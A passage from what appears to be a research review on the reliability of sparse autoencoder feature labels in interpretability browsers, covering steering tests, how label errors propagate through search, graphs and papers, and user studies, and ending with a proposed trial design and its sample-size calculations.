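A real effect can also fit several labels. Steered text about coffee is compatible with "coffee", "hot drinks" and "coffee culture", and it doesn't show which inputs activate the feature. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee-related features in layer 18 alone, and their labels didn't predict which coffee terms would activate each one most. Users liked steering views in some experiments, but this doesn't show that the views helped them notice such problems.

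Steering results are also harder to interpret at high strengths. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, researchers held a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum activation, and the model advised walking across a bridge to get to the grocery store instead of just walking. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, gradient estimates agreed in direction with nearly all steering results at the maximum activation, but at five times the maximum, most results differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size. An effect that appears only at such strengths may be weak evidence of what the feature does when it fires naturally, so a label should have to pass a steering test at or below the maximum activation.

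The full steering test described above requires 130 generated texts per feature, ten of them unsteered. At 50 tokens per text, testing a dictionary of 131,072 features would take about 850 million tokens, so a browser would have to reserve this test, like the longer counterexample searches, for selected features. For those features, the page should show the counts before any sample text, for example "matched the label on 7 of 10 prompts at maximum activation; similar feature 2, random direction 1, unsteered 0". The program could pick one success and one failure at random to include in the samples.

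## How label errors travel through search, maps and circuit graphs

A feature page can show scores, histograms and steering counts. Researchers also see labels in search results, maps, circuit graphs, downloaded files and papers, which often omit that evidence.

### Search by label text

When someone searches Neuronpedia's 50 million features and similar objects by label, a wrong label can keep a relevant feature out of the results or put an irrelevant one in.

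A feature without a label can't appear at all. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit for analysing collections of text with SAE features. They found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. They suggest that Goodfire, which trained the SAE, may have removed many harmful features. If so, labels are missing most often for the features a safety researcher would be most likely to search for.

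A search for a rare concept can return more false hits than correct ones even if most labels are right. Suppose 50 of 131,072 features respond to deception, and 40 of them have labels that mention it. If 0.05% of the other features have labels that wrongly mention deception, the search returns those 40 features plus about 66 false hits. About 38% of the results then respond to deception.

Searching by activation avoids this dependence on labels. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes contrastive methods that compare each feature's average activation on texts with and without a property. Neuronpedia also lets users search for features that activate on their own text. The results of both depend on the chosen texts, and a feature they find may respond only to a word that is common in those texts. A browser could search by both label and activation, and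 highlight features that only one search finds. A feature found only by label may have a wrong label, or the texts may not contain its trigger. One found only by activation may have an incomplete label.

AI agents can also search for features. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) scores each feature that an agent submits for a concept by how prominently it activates on relevant texts compared with an expert's choice, how well it separates those texts from confusable and neutral ones, and whether steering with it moves the output towards the concept. None of these measures depends on the feature's existing label, so an agent can't do well just by finding a feature with the right name.

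### Maps, clusters and correlations

A map that positions features by their label text shows similarity between labels rather than between features. It would place all 101 "plural nouns" features described earlier at the same point. Correcting the labels would not change a map based on the features' directions or on how often they fire together.

Jiang and colleagues use labels to choose which features to analyze. To sort 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by reasoning style, they kept the 500 features whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning" and grouped the solutions by which of these features fired. One group used transition words such as "First" and "Then", and another used connectors such as "so" and "since". These are real differences in how the solutions are written, but verbal cues of this kind also activated supposed reasoning features in the counterexample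 tests. A reader who saw only the filter phrase might conclude that the groups differ in how the problems were solved.

Label errors do more damage when a program looks for surprising results. Jiang and colleagues search for unexpected correlations with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of documents in which feature $i$ fires, and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which features $i$ and $j$ both fire. The NPMI is 1 if the two always fire together and 0 if they are independent. To leave out obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the program keeps only pairs with a high NPMI and dissimilar labels. One test used an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2.

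Suppose two features for dogs each fire in 1% of documents and fire together in 0.8%, which gives an NPMI of 0.91. With correct labels, the filter discards the pair. If one is wrongly labelled "garden furniture", the pair passes the filter and looks like a surprising link between dogs and garden furniture. The filter therefore selects for label errors, because a wrong label makes an ordinary correlation look interesting. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by relabelling both features in each pair, having a judge model look for the two properties in a sample of the texts, and recalculating the NPMI. The pairs from their method generally did better on this check than those from a language model or a topic model.

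### Circuit graphs grouped by label

Researchers usually simplify circuit graphs, also called attribution graphs, by combining related features into named groups called supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite an estimate that annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours. They automated the work with GPT-5 mini. It first labels each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, then groups the features using only these labels, the prompt and the model's top three predictions.

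They compared the groups with human annotations of 15 graphs. In the feature test, a judge tries to pick the group's member from ten feature labels. In the text test, the judge tries to pick the five of ten texts that activate features in the group.

| Grouping | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
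| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automated groups beat the human ones only on the feature test, which compares labels with a group description made from labels, so a group of features with the same wrong label could get a perfect score. On the text test, which uses activations, the human groups and the automated groups of similar size scored about the same.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. But these were well-studied questions with a known intermediate step. On arithmetic, the groups' names were too coarse to capture the known structure.

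Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia sentences, used a language model's ratings to select ten for manual review, and found two of those interesting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many active features had labels about rivers although the prompt doesn't mention water. Further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. But the graph would look the same if the features responded to place names and their river labels were wrong. As with the correlations, a search for surprising graphs may favour graphs with wrong labels. Running the features on road names with no connection to rivers would help rule out a labelling error.

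*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by their behaviour on a few new prompts instead of by existing labels. In the Dallas prompt, one feature fires on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the new prompts, it also fires on "the" and "as", mostly just before the word "capital", so the method names it "Say (capital)".

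They tested the groups by suppressing one entity's features, amplifying another's, and checking whether the answer changed to match the second entity. The table shows the share of successful swaps.

| Task | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
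| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The named groups clearly work better than the controls, but the success rates are inflated because each swap could use any of seven combinations of groups, and a failed first attempt was followed by a search for a better steering strength. The random-feature controls had the same options, so those options don't explain the gap. A successful swap also shows that the groups work together, but not that every feature has the right name.

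### Five labels in one claim

Suppose a claim about a circuit rests on five labels, each right with probability 0.8. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

So although four of the five labels are right on average, the full claim is right only about a third of the time. The 0.8 is the probability that a label is right, which isn't the same as an explanation score of 0.80.

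Label errors are often not independent, because the same explainer may have written all five labels from the strongest examples in the same corpus. Suppose each label has a 95% chance of being right in half of all circuits, where the features are easy to label, and a 65% chance in the other half. The average chance is still 80%.

| | Independent errors | Easy and hard circuits | All right or all wrong together |
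|---|---|---|---|
| All five labels right | 33% | 44% | 80% |
| At least three wrong | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| All five wrong | 0.03% | 0.3% | 20% |

When label errors share a cause, the whole claim is more likely to be right, but it is also more likely to be mostly wrong. A mostly wrong claim is hard to notice because labels with the same mistake can fit together well. For example, an explainer that always describes the surrounding topic instead of the next word could produce a consistent but wrong account of a circuit. If an error in one label makes errors in the circuit's other labels less likely, the chance that all five are right can fall below 33%. If we know only that each label is right 80% of the time, the chance that all five are right could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

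The problem gets worse when a researcher picks five features because their labels fit a hypothesis. The same kind of selection occurred in the search for deception, where only 38% of the hits were labeled correctly, even though most labels in the dictionary could be right.

Groups of features can reduce the risk. Suppose each of the five steps is a group of five features, and a group's name is correct if at least three of its labels are. If label errors are independent, each name has a 94% chance of being correct and the whole claim has a 74% chance. If the labels within each group are always right or wrong together, the extra features don't help, and the whole claim's chance is 33% again.

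### Exports, benchmarks and papers

Researchers can download labels from Neuronpedia or request them through its API and use them as data. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the *AxBench* benchmark from lists of labels for Gemma Scope features. GPT-4o mini wrote texts for each of 500 labels per layer, and *AxBench* compares each labelled SAE feature with other ways to detect the concept or steer towards it. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were not competitive on either task.

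Some of the competing methods learn a direction from texts written for the label, so they can do well even if the label doesn't fit the feature. The SAE has to use the existing feature, so a wrong label may make it fail. The comparison therefore tests the feature and its label together. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* provides some evidence that this matters. It reports that SAE steering scores on the benchmark rose almost threefold after filtering for features with a suitable effect on the output. The filter may also have removed correctly labelled features with weak effects, so the increase doesn't measure how many labels were wrong.

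*From Input to Output* (2026) repeated the comparison for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. A judge given evidence about both inputs and outputs selected features that steered better, raising a summary score by 23.2% over no filter and by 30.5% over the output filter. This implies that the output filter did about 6% worse than no filter, so evidence about outputs alone is apparently not a reliable way to repair a list of labels.

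Papers often use labels in sentences such as "the model uses a plural nouns feature". McCann argues that readers should take this to mean one of the features with that label. A file that keeps only the labels also loses all the qualifications in the expert notes. In McCann's sample, 39 of the 70 notes contained words such as "mostly" or "except".

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained classifiers on SAE features to predict when an AI agent needs a tool and how risky its next action is. Classifiers trained directly on the models' activations predicted the need for a tool more accurately (81.8% against 75.3% for GPT-OSS 20B, and 81.0% against 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B). Tatsat and Shater prefer the SAE version because people can inspect its features when they audit a decision, but this advantage depends largely on good labels.

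They write that the strongest features for risk emphasise authentication, accounts and credentials. This description fits all five labels they list for Gemma, but only one of the five for GPT-OSS. The other four include "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data". A reader who saw only the summary sentence would overestimate how well it describes GPT-OSS.

### Checking labels before use

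To compare datasets, Jiang and colleagues select the 200 features whose frequency differs most between them. An explainer then relabels each feature from ten documents that activate it and ten that don't, rather than relying on the existing label. The non-activating documents help the explainer avoid labels that fit almost any text. Because the features are selected by frequency, a bad label can't exclude one at this stage.

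The model then uses a second prompt to combine the new labels into hypotheses. This prompt includes an activating and a non-activating document for each feature, a warning that some labels are wrong, and an instruction to ignore features whose label doesn't match the marked tokens. A judge then checks every response in the datasets for the proposed property. Even with relabelling, the method used between an eighth and half as many tokens as asking a language model to find the differences directly.

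The documents used for relabelling also matter. When Jiang and colleagues relabelled all features using web text and chatbot conversations, search improved on datasets similar to those texts. A label that works for chatbot conversations may therefore need another check before someone uses it for medical records.

Tatsat and Shater treat Neuronpedia's labels "only as a cross-check" and write their own for a small number of features. This protects them from relying on a single label, but their method has a similar weakness. They both write and check their labels using the strongest examples, so they may not notice when a label doesn't fit weaker activations. Their ablation test doesn't depend on the labels. Setting ten features to zero changed four of ten decisions by the GPT-OSS classifier, which supports the claim that the classifier relies on these features, whatever they represent.

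Using different models to write and judge labels can reduce shared errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* had Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B write labels and test each other's. The tests also included examples where the labelled feature was inactive but a feature with a similar direction fired. A mistake that only one model makes is more likely to show up in these tests. But both models wrote their labels from examples in the same corpus, so changing the judge doesn't correct for what that corpus leaves out.

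### Marks for lists, graphs and files

A browser could keep some of the evidence with each label by adding a short mark wherever the label appears. The entries below are examples of possible marks.

| Label | Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| dashboard | Untested | No test on held-out text |
| coffee | Inputs passed, outputs 7/10 | Passed an input test and matched the steering prediction on seven of ten prompts |
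| citation numbers | Disputed | Another label makes different predictions |
| plural nouns | 1 of 101 | Another 100 features have the same label |

A warning on untested labels is the most important of these, because readers could take a missing score to mean there is no problem. The browser should distinguish "untested" from "failed" and from a score near chance, which is a test result.

In a circuit graph, untested features could have dashed borders. A group could show how many of its labels have passed a test, for example "Texas, 3 of 5 tested", since an average score could hide two bad labels among three good ones. Users could open the excerpts and test counts from the mark without leaving the graph.

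Labels also need version numbers. If a new explainer changes a label from "citation numbers" to "say 8", a saved graph should keep the old label and indicate that a newer one exists. Each version should record the explainer, the method, the corpus and the date. Neuronpedia gives each feature page its own link and lets users compile pages into lists or embed them in other sites. The link identifies the feature, but the page may change, so a citation should also link to a fixed copy of the label and evidence.

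Exported files should contain the same information, with the model, layer, dictionary and feature number in separate columns from the label. Someone could then correct the label without losing track of the feature. Papers could also give the feature's number and a test result at first mention, then use the label as a nickname.

### Cost and selection

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. More recently, Patel and colleagues used a newer model to label and group the features in a graph, which cost about $0.05 for 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for about 585. At the second rate, 1.5 million features would cost about $1,500, which is similar to EleutherAI's lower estimate. That figure includes grouping the features but not scoring individual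 labels.

Tests can cost much more than labels. EleutherAI priced one detection prompt with five examples at $125 per million features with GPT-4o mini and $2,540 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. McCann estimates that discrimination scores cost roughly 32 times as much, so scoring 1.5 million features would cost about $6,000 or $122,000, depending on the model.

Even the compute-heavy tests are practical for a single claim. The full steering test described earlier would take 32,500 generated tokens for five features, while Patel and colleagues' pipeline generates 214,000 tokens to annotate one dense graph.

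When a claim depends on several labels, researchers should usually test the least certain one first. Suppose four labels each have a 90% chance of being right and a fifth has a 50% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 33%. Settling the fifth label, and correcting it if necessary, would raise that chance to 66%, while doing the same for one of the others would raise it only to 36%. Researchers can leave a doubtful label until later if the claim doesn't depend on it.

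A browser could prioritize the features in a dictionary that appear in many searches, saved graphs or papers, and those with conflicting labels. EleutherAI suggests something similar, using methods that take little compute to find disagreements and then agents to run more detailed tests. The forum experiment on NLA labels led to another proposal, which its author has not tested. The idea is to measure how similar the text is around a feature's strongest activations, use a low-compute method for features with an obvious pattern, and leave the rest to people.

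Testing only important or suspicious features would give a distorted estimate of how often labels are wrong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by evaluating both the 100 features whose removal does the most damage and a random sample of 100 active features. A browser could test its labels the same way. If 20 labels in a random sample of 100 were wrong, the error rate for all features of the kind sampled would probably be between 13% and 29%, and the browser could show that range next to every untested label.

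## What experiments with people have measured

The displays described so far can expose particular errors, but only if readers notice and understand what they see. Researchers have studied different versions of whether they do. Some asked users whether they liked a browser, while others tested whether people could say where a feature fires.

### Four outcomes

A display can help its readers in four ways, and success in one doesn't guarantee success in another. Suppose researchers add a panel of counterexamples to the page of the "plant" feature, which also fires when "plant" means a factory. They could measure any of these outcomes:

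| Outcome | What the researchers ask | Result in favour of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | How helpful was the panel, from 1 to 5? | High ratings |
| Prediction | Which of these ten new sentences activate the feature? | More correct answers than without the panel |
| Calibration | How sure are you of each answer? | Confidence closer to actual accuracy |
| Conclusion | Would you report this as a feature for plants and vegetation? | More readers reject the wrong label |

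Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score measures both together by comparing $p_i$, a reader's stated probability that answer $i$ is right, with $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If two readers each get six of ten answers right, one who is 90% sure of every answer scores 0.33 and one who is 60% sure scores 0.24. Always answering "50%" scores 0.25, which is better than the overconfident reader's score. A vivid steering result could worsen readers' scores if it makes them more certain without making them more accurate.

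Readers may like a test box because it keeps confirming what they already believe. They may also predict when a feature fires more accurately with a new display and still accept the same wrong label. In studying how label errors spread, readers' conclusions matter most. A researcher who likes the counterexample panel but still reports a mislabeled feature as a vegetation feature has passed the error on.

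### Two browsers and their users

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz, the browser with the activation-similarity matrix, on 12 computer science students. All had taken part in language-model research, and three had worked on explainability. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their choice. They then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

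The students rated ten statements on a five-point scale. The averages ranged from 4.33 for "It is easy to learn the system" to 4.67 for "I will use this system again". Of the 120 answers, 116 were positive and the other four were neutral.

Ratings this similar can't show which display helped most. The statement about the view that shows activations on typed text averaged 4.42 (95% interval about 3.9 to 4.9), and the averages for all the other statements fall inside that interval. The study also had no comparison group that used another browser or a version of ConceptViz with one view removed.

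The search for "negative emotions" could have been used to measure accuracy, but the paper doesn't give a correct answer or report how many students found a suitable feature. The ratings only show that the students found ConceptViz helpful, which isn't enough to establish the abstract's claim that it helps researchers build more accurate mental models of features.

The interviews give some hints about individual displays. One student valued the excerpts whose activation disagreed with their similarity to the label, which are the excerpts in the matrix most likely to be counterexamples to the label. Another called the steering view the best-designed part of the system. A third said that users sometimes needed several attempts to learn anything from it. A striking output after several attempts may be due to chance, so users could like this view and still be misled by it.

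Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) describe a similar pilot study in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their browser, SAEfarer, shows the SAE features of a model that sorts texts into categories, and how each feature relates to the model's correct and incorrect decisions. Five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability used it in two-hour video calls. They answered practice questions to check that they could read the charts, then spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles into four topics.

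The five participants gave SAEfarer scores between 70 and 90 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. The average of 79 counts as "good", although with only five people the 95% interval runs from about 70 to 88. Like the ConceptViz ratings, these scores measure how much people liked the tool, without a baseline for comparison.

The students' complaints are more useful than their scores. SAEfarer showed only a few tokens around each strong activation, and the students wanted to see the whole article. When a feature fired mostly on articles counted as misclassified, they couldn't tell from the excerpts whether the model or the dataset had the topic wrong.

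Short excerpts also caused problems in the test box, because a pasted excerpt may not activate the feature as the original text did. A reader could mistake this for a counterexample to the label. A button that sends the full original text to the test box would prevent this mistake. Kerrigan and colleagues also concluded that users need better ways to check their understanding of a feature, which a liking score can't provide.

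### Rating whether a feature has a pattern

In another kind of study, raters look at a feature's examples and decide whether it is interpretable. This falls between liking and prediction on the scale of outcomes, because the raters judge the feature rather than the page, but nobody tests whether their interpretation is right.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used such ratings for image models. The raters saw 640 pages for each layer, some for SAE features and some for single neurons, without knowing which was which. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" (1, 0.5 or 0 points) and added a brief explanation. The researchers first did this themselves. In case their expectations had influenced the result, they then paid 16 students with no special knowledge of the field to repeat it. Both groups rated features as more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

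Hiding the source of each page makes the comparison between features and neurons fair, but a "yes" can still be wrong. In the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns along random directions about as often as for neurons. A second group could have provided a stricter test by using the explanations to predict activations on new images.

Earlier work on image models commonly showed only the whole images that activate a feature most. The paper's new pages also show the image patches with the strongest activations and the image's class, and the paper claims that this significantly improves interpretability. It gives the plausible reason that a feature in an early layer may respond to a single patch, such as one containing an L-shaped corner, and the whole image doesn't show readers where to look.

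The paper reports no ratings for pages without the added patches. The researchers already had raters and a blind procedure, so they could have tested the claim by removing the patches from a random half of the pages.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave their raters a much fuller page. It showed the feature's 20 strongest examples, random examples from weaker activation ranges, the tokens the feature promotes, and the attention heads and earlier tokens that contributed to each activation. Two of the researchers inspected 30 random features per SAE and looked for a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest examples and throughout the weaker ones.

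Raters judged 80% of the features in GPT-2 Small to be interpretable, averaged over its layers, and 66% of those in an SAE for Gemma 2B. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from 47% to 83%, but it accounts only for the random choice of 30 features. Kissane and colleagues also expect raters to make mistakes. They may be overconfident about a feature with several meanings or overlook an abstract pattern. For example, raters who accepted 90% of the interpretable features and half of the others would accept 66% of all features in an SAE where only 40% are interpretable.

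Requiring a pattern in the weaker examples probably prevented some overly narrow interpretations. The study can't show how many, because every feature had the same kind of page.

Kissane and colleagues tested one interpretation more thoroughly. Their hypothesis was that a feature fired on a word if that word had come directly before "board" earlier in the text. On random repeated text, the feature fired only where "board" was due to follow, which is evidence against the alternative that it responds to any repeated sequence. To check whether it fires whenever the model predicts "board", they used a sentence that ends with fingernails on "a chalk". The model confidently predicted "board", but the feature did not fire until they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence.

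These tests affect the conclusion directly, as did the counterexamples that overturned the claims about reasoning features. But in both cases, researchers designed the tests. Readers who see a label and a test box on a page may not think of rival explanations, let alone write test sentences that distinguish between them.

### Predicting activations

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested people's predictions using SAE features of an image model. Participants saw five bird photographs that strongly activated a feature. A grid divided each photograph into 16 squares, each marked as having low, medium or high activation. Participants wrote down what they thought the feature responds to, then predicted the activation of every square in ten new photographs, five with strong activations and five chosen at random.

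The study covered only two features, one for tree branches and one for water, and took 25 minutes on average. The scores are correlations between predicted and true activations. Gemma, a language model, did the same task using written captions of the squares.

| Feature | Participants' average | Standard deviation between participants | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.88 |

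Most participants correctly named branches and water in the first step, yet their predictions were far from perfect. People can therefore know the right label without knowing where and how strongly a feature fires. The label "water", for example, isn't enough to decide whether a square with a narrow strip of water should count as medium or high.

Six of the 20 test photographs didn't activate the relevant feature in any square. Seven of the 16 participants in the analysis recognised all or almost all of these cases, and Chiaburu and colleagues noticed that these seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. This is a small observation made after the fact, but the skill is important because readers have to recognise where a feature doesn't activate to notice that its label is too broad.

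Chiaburu and colleagues started with 21 participants and removed five (almost a quarter) whose explanations for both features were missing or very unspecific, such as "an object part". This is defensible if the aim is to compare an automated score with people who understood the task. In a test of displays, it would remove readers the display didn't help.

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the human scores with Gemma's, image by image, and found a correlation of 0.62. They take this as evidence that the automated score reflects how people perceive features. But the comparison used only 14 photographs for two features, and the 95% interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. Researchers could use language models as cheap test readers while designing a study, but this result gives little reason to replace people with them.

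All participants saw the same kind of page, so the study doesn't show which display helps. An older experiment with image networks did vary the display. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues compared real images that strongly activate part of a network with artificial images optimised to do so. People predicted activations better from the real ones. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* cites this work to explain why it shows real images.

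A feature browser can use the same method by having users mark where they expect a feature to fire, as suggested earlier for the test box, and scoring their answers. The accuracy figures probably don't apply to text, however. People can take in a photograph at a glance, but they have to read a text, and the reason a feature fires on one token may be several sentences back. Branches and water are also easier concepts than many of those in a language model.

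The experiment with real and artificial images is a reason to test example selection with people too. Explainer models wrote labels with slightly higher fuzzing scores when they were given quantile-sampled examples instead of top examples. People might benefit from a wider range of examples more than the models did, or they might ignore the weakly activating ones.

### Where the studies fall on the scale

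| Study | People | Display varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 12 students | No | Liking |
| Kerrigan and colleagues | 5 PhD students | No | Liking |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | The researchers and 16 students | No | Rated interpretability |
| Kissane and colleagues | 2 researchers | No | Rated interpretability |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | 21 people, 16 in the analysis | No | Prediction |
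| Borowski and colleagues | Participants in a prediction task | Yes | Prediction |

None of the five SAE studies measured whether readers' confidence matched their accuracy or whether a display changed their conclusions. None tested a single display by randomly adding or removing it. The table leaves out the crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues because its workers judged whether images contained a concept, which measures the labels rather than the readers.

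### Label first or evidence first?

Feature pages usually put the label at the top, so people read it first. This could cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reader who has just read "citation numbers" may look for citations in the excerpts, find them, and miss that the next token is always "8", which they might have noticed without the label.

The studies above don't settle whether this happens. The raters of image and attention features and the participants in the prediction study worked out explanations from the examples. ConceptViz users start with a search that matches their query to label text, so the labels affect what they see. Comparing these studies would reveal little about the effect of order, because they also differ in their features, tasks and participants.

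Hiding the label may also leave some readers unable to find any pattern. The five participants whom Chiaburu and colleagues excluded gave no usable explanation, even after seeing examples of fairly obvious features. A correct label would have helped them, though a wrong one might have misled them. Hiding labels everywhere would also make search results almost useless, because people need some text to decide which features to open.

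A browser could avoid most of this burden by hiding the label only when a reader wants to cite a feature or add it to a saved graph. The reader would see the examples, write a short guess or choose "no pattern", and then see the label. If the guess conflicts with the label, the browser could suggest a text that fits only one of them. It could also store the guess as an alternative label, marked as written before the reader saw the existing one.

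This procedure is a reasonable guess about what would help, and a browser could test it by randomly assigning readers to either order.

### A trial of one display

A trial could measure all four outcomes for a single display. The example here tests whether quantile-sampled examples help readers reject wrong labels.

The researchers first need features whose labels they know are wrong. One of SAEfarer's features illustrates a suitable case. It activates most strongly on words such as "bombs" and "weapons" in news about nuclear arms, and more weakly on words such as "troops" and "threat" in reports on other conflicts. The label "nuclear weapons" would therefore be too narrow, but a page with only the top examples would hide the problem.

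To find wrong labels, the researchers could draw a random sample of labels, test each on a large set of texts that the trial will not show, and keep those that clearly fail. They should not find them by reading the same weak examples that the trial will show, because the new display would then contain the answer to every question and the trial would exaggerate how useful the display is. A random sample would also contain labels that are too broad, too narrow or for the wrong property about as often as they occur in the browser. Quantile-sampled examples may do little to expose labels that are too broad, and the trial should be able to detect that.

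Each participant would see 12 feature pages in random order, six with wrong labels and six with correct ones. Both groups would see the label, the promoted tokens, the density and the ten strongest examples. One group would also see ten examples from across the range of strengths, while the other would see the next ten strongest. Both groups would then have the same amount to read, so any difference between them would come from the choice of examples.

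The researchers should show each participant only one of the two versions. A participant who has seen misleading top examples on one page may become suspicious of the next, even if that page has no weak examples. Showing both versions to the same person would therefore make the difference between them look smaller than it is.

On each page, participants would answer four questions:

1. Would you cite this feature as evidence that the model represents what the label describes?
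2. How confident are you in that decision, from 50% to 100%?
3. On which of these six new texts does the feature fire?
4. How helpful was this page, from 1 to 5?

The decision comes first because the new texts in the third question could expose a wrong label. The main outcome is the share of wrong labels that participants reject, and the researchers should commit to this measure before the trial.

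### How many people the trial needs

Suppose readers reject 50% of wrong labels without the new display, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 70%. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be these two rates and $\bar p$ their average. The number of independent judgements per group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For 50% and 70%, $n$ is about 93. Smaller effects need many more judgements:

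| Correct rejections without and with the display | Independent judgements per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |

Six judgements from one person are not independent, because some people are more suspicious or more careful than others. If each person judges $m$ wrong labels and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, the required number grows by a factor of

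$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With six wrong labels per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5. Each group then needs about 140 judgements, or 24 people. A correlation of 0.3 would raise this to 39 people. A small pilot could estimate the correlation and the starting rate, which is only assumed to be 50% here.

At 24 people per group, the trial would need 48 participants, almost three times as many as the ConceptViz and SAEfarer studies had together. Kerrigan and colleagues paid each participant $50 for two hours, and at that rate 48 one-hour sessions would cost only $1,200. Finding 48 people who have used a feature browser may be harder than paying them. Students could take part after some training, but the results might not apply to experts, who may already distrust labels.

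An experiment with only two features, like the study of branches and water, couldn't show whether a display works for features in general, even with thousands of participants. In this trial, 24 people would make 144 judgements of wrong labels per group. If these cover 48 features, three people in each group would judge each wrong label.

A logistic model can separate differences between readers from differences between features. For reader $r$ and the wrong label of feature $f$, let $\pi_{rf}$ be the probability of rejection and let $x_r$ be 1 if the reader has the new display and 0 if not:

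$$\ln\frac{\pi_{rf}}{1-\pi_{rf}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_r + u_r + v_f + w_f x_r$$

Here $u_r$ is how readily the reader rejects labels, $v_f$ is how easy this label is to reject, and $w_f$ is how much more or less the display helps with this feature than with others. The display's average effect is $\beta_1$. For a typical reader and feature, a rise from 50% to 70% corresponds to a $\beta_1$ of about 0.85. If $w_f$ varies a lot, the researchers need more features, because adding readers for the same 48 features would not help much.

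### Suspicion, dropouts and null results

A display could simply make readers reject more labels of every kind, and the six correct labels would reveal this. Consider these invented results:

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 50% | 70% |
| Correct labels rejected | 20% | 40% |
| Correct decisions overall | 65% | 65% |

A display that makes readers doubt every label would pass a test that uses only wrong labels, even though it doesn't help readers tell right labels from wrong ones. Weak examples could have this effect because they often look messy even when the label is good. Counterexample panels could too, if they show failures without the number of tests.

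The researchers should count everyone they assigned to a group, including people who give up or write "I don't know". If the fuller page confuses some readers so much that they stop, that is an effect of the page. The researchers could treat a missing decision on a wrong label as a failure to reject it.

A trial of this size can easily miss a small benefit. If both groups rejected half of the wrong labels, the 95% interval around the difference would extend about 14 percentage points in either direction. That result wouldn't justify removing a display from a browser, though researchers could fairly conclude that a very large benefit is unlikely.

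People who know that a study is about wrong labels will probably check them more carefully than usual, so the instructions should present the task as ordinary research. For example, participants could choose features to cite in a short report on how a model represents international conflict, and learn only afterwards that some of the candidates were wrongly labelled. The main outcome would be the share of reports that cite a wrongly labelled feature, which is closer to a researcher's real conclusion than the answer to a yes-or-no question.

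### Testing several displays together

Testing six displays, each in its own group, against a shared control group would take about 1,008 independent judgements. Each of the six comparisons is another chance of a false positive, so the researchers would have to correct for this. Dividing the 5% limit by six raises the requirement from 93 to about 144 judgements for each of the seven groups.

A factorial design needs far fewer judgements, about 288 independent ones in total before adjusting for several judgements by one person. The browser would switch each display on or off at random for each participant, independently of the others. About half the participants would see a histogram, for example, and about half would see counterexamples. Every judgement would count towards all six comparisons. The order of label and evidence could be a seventh setting, which would require a slightly larger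 sample.

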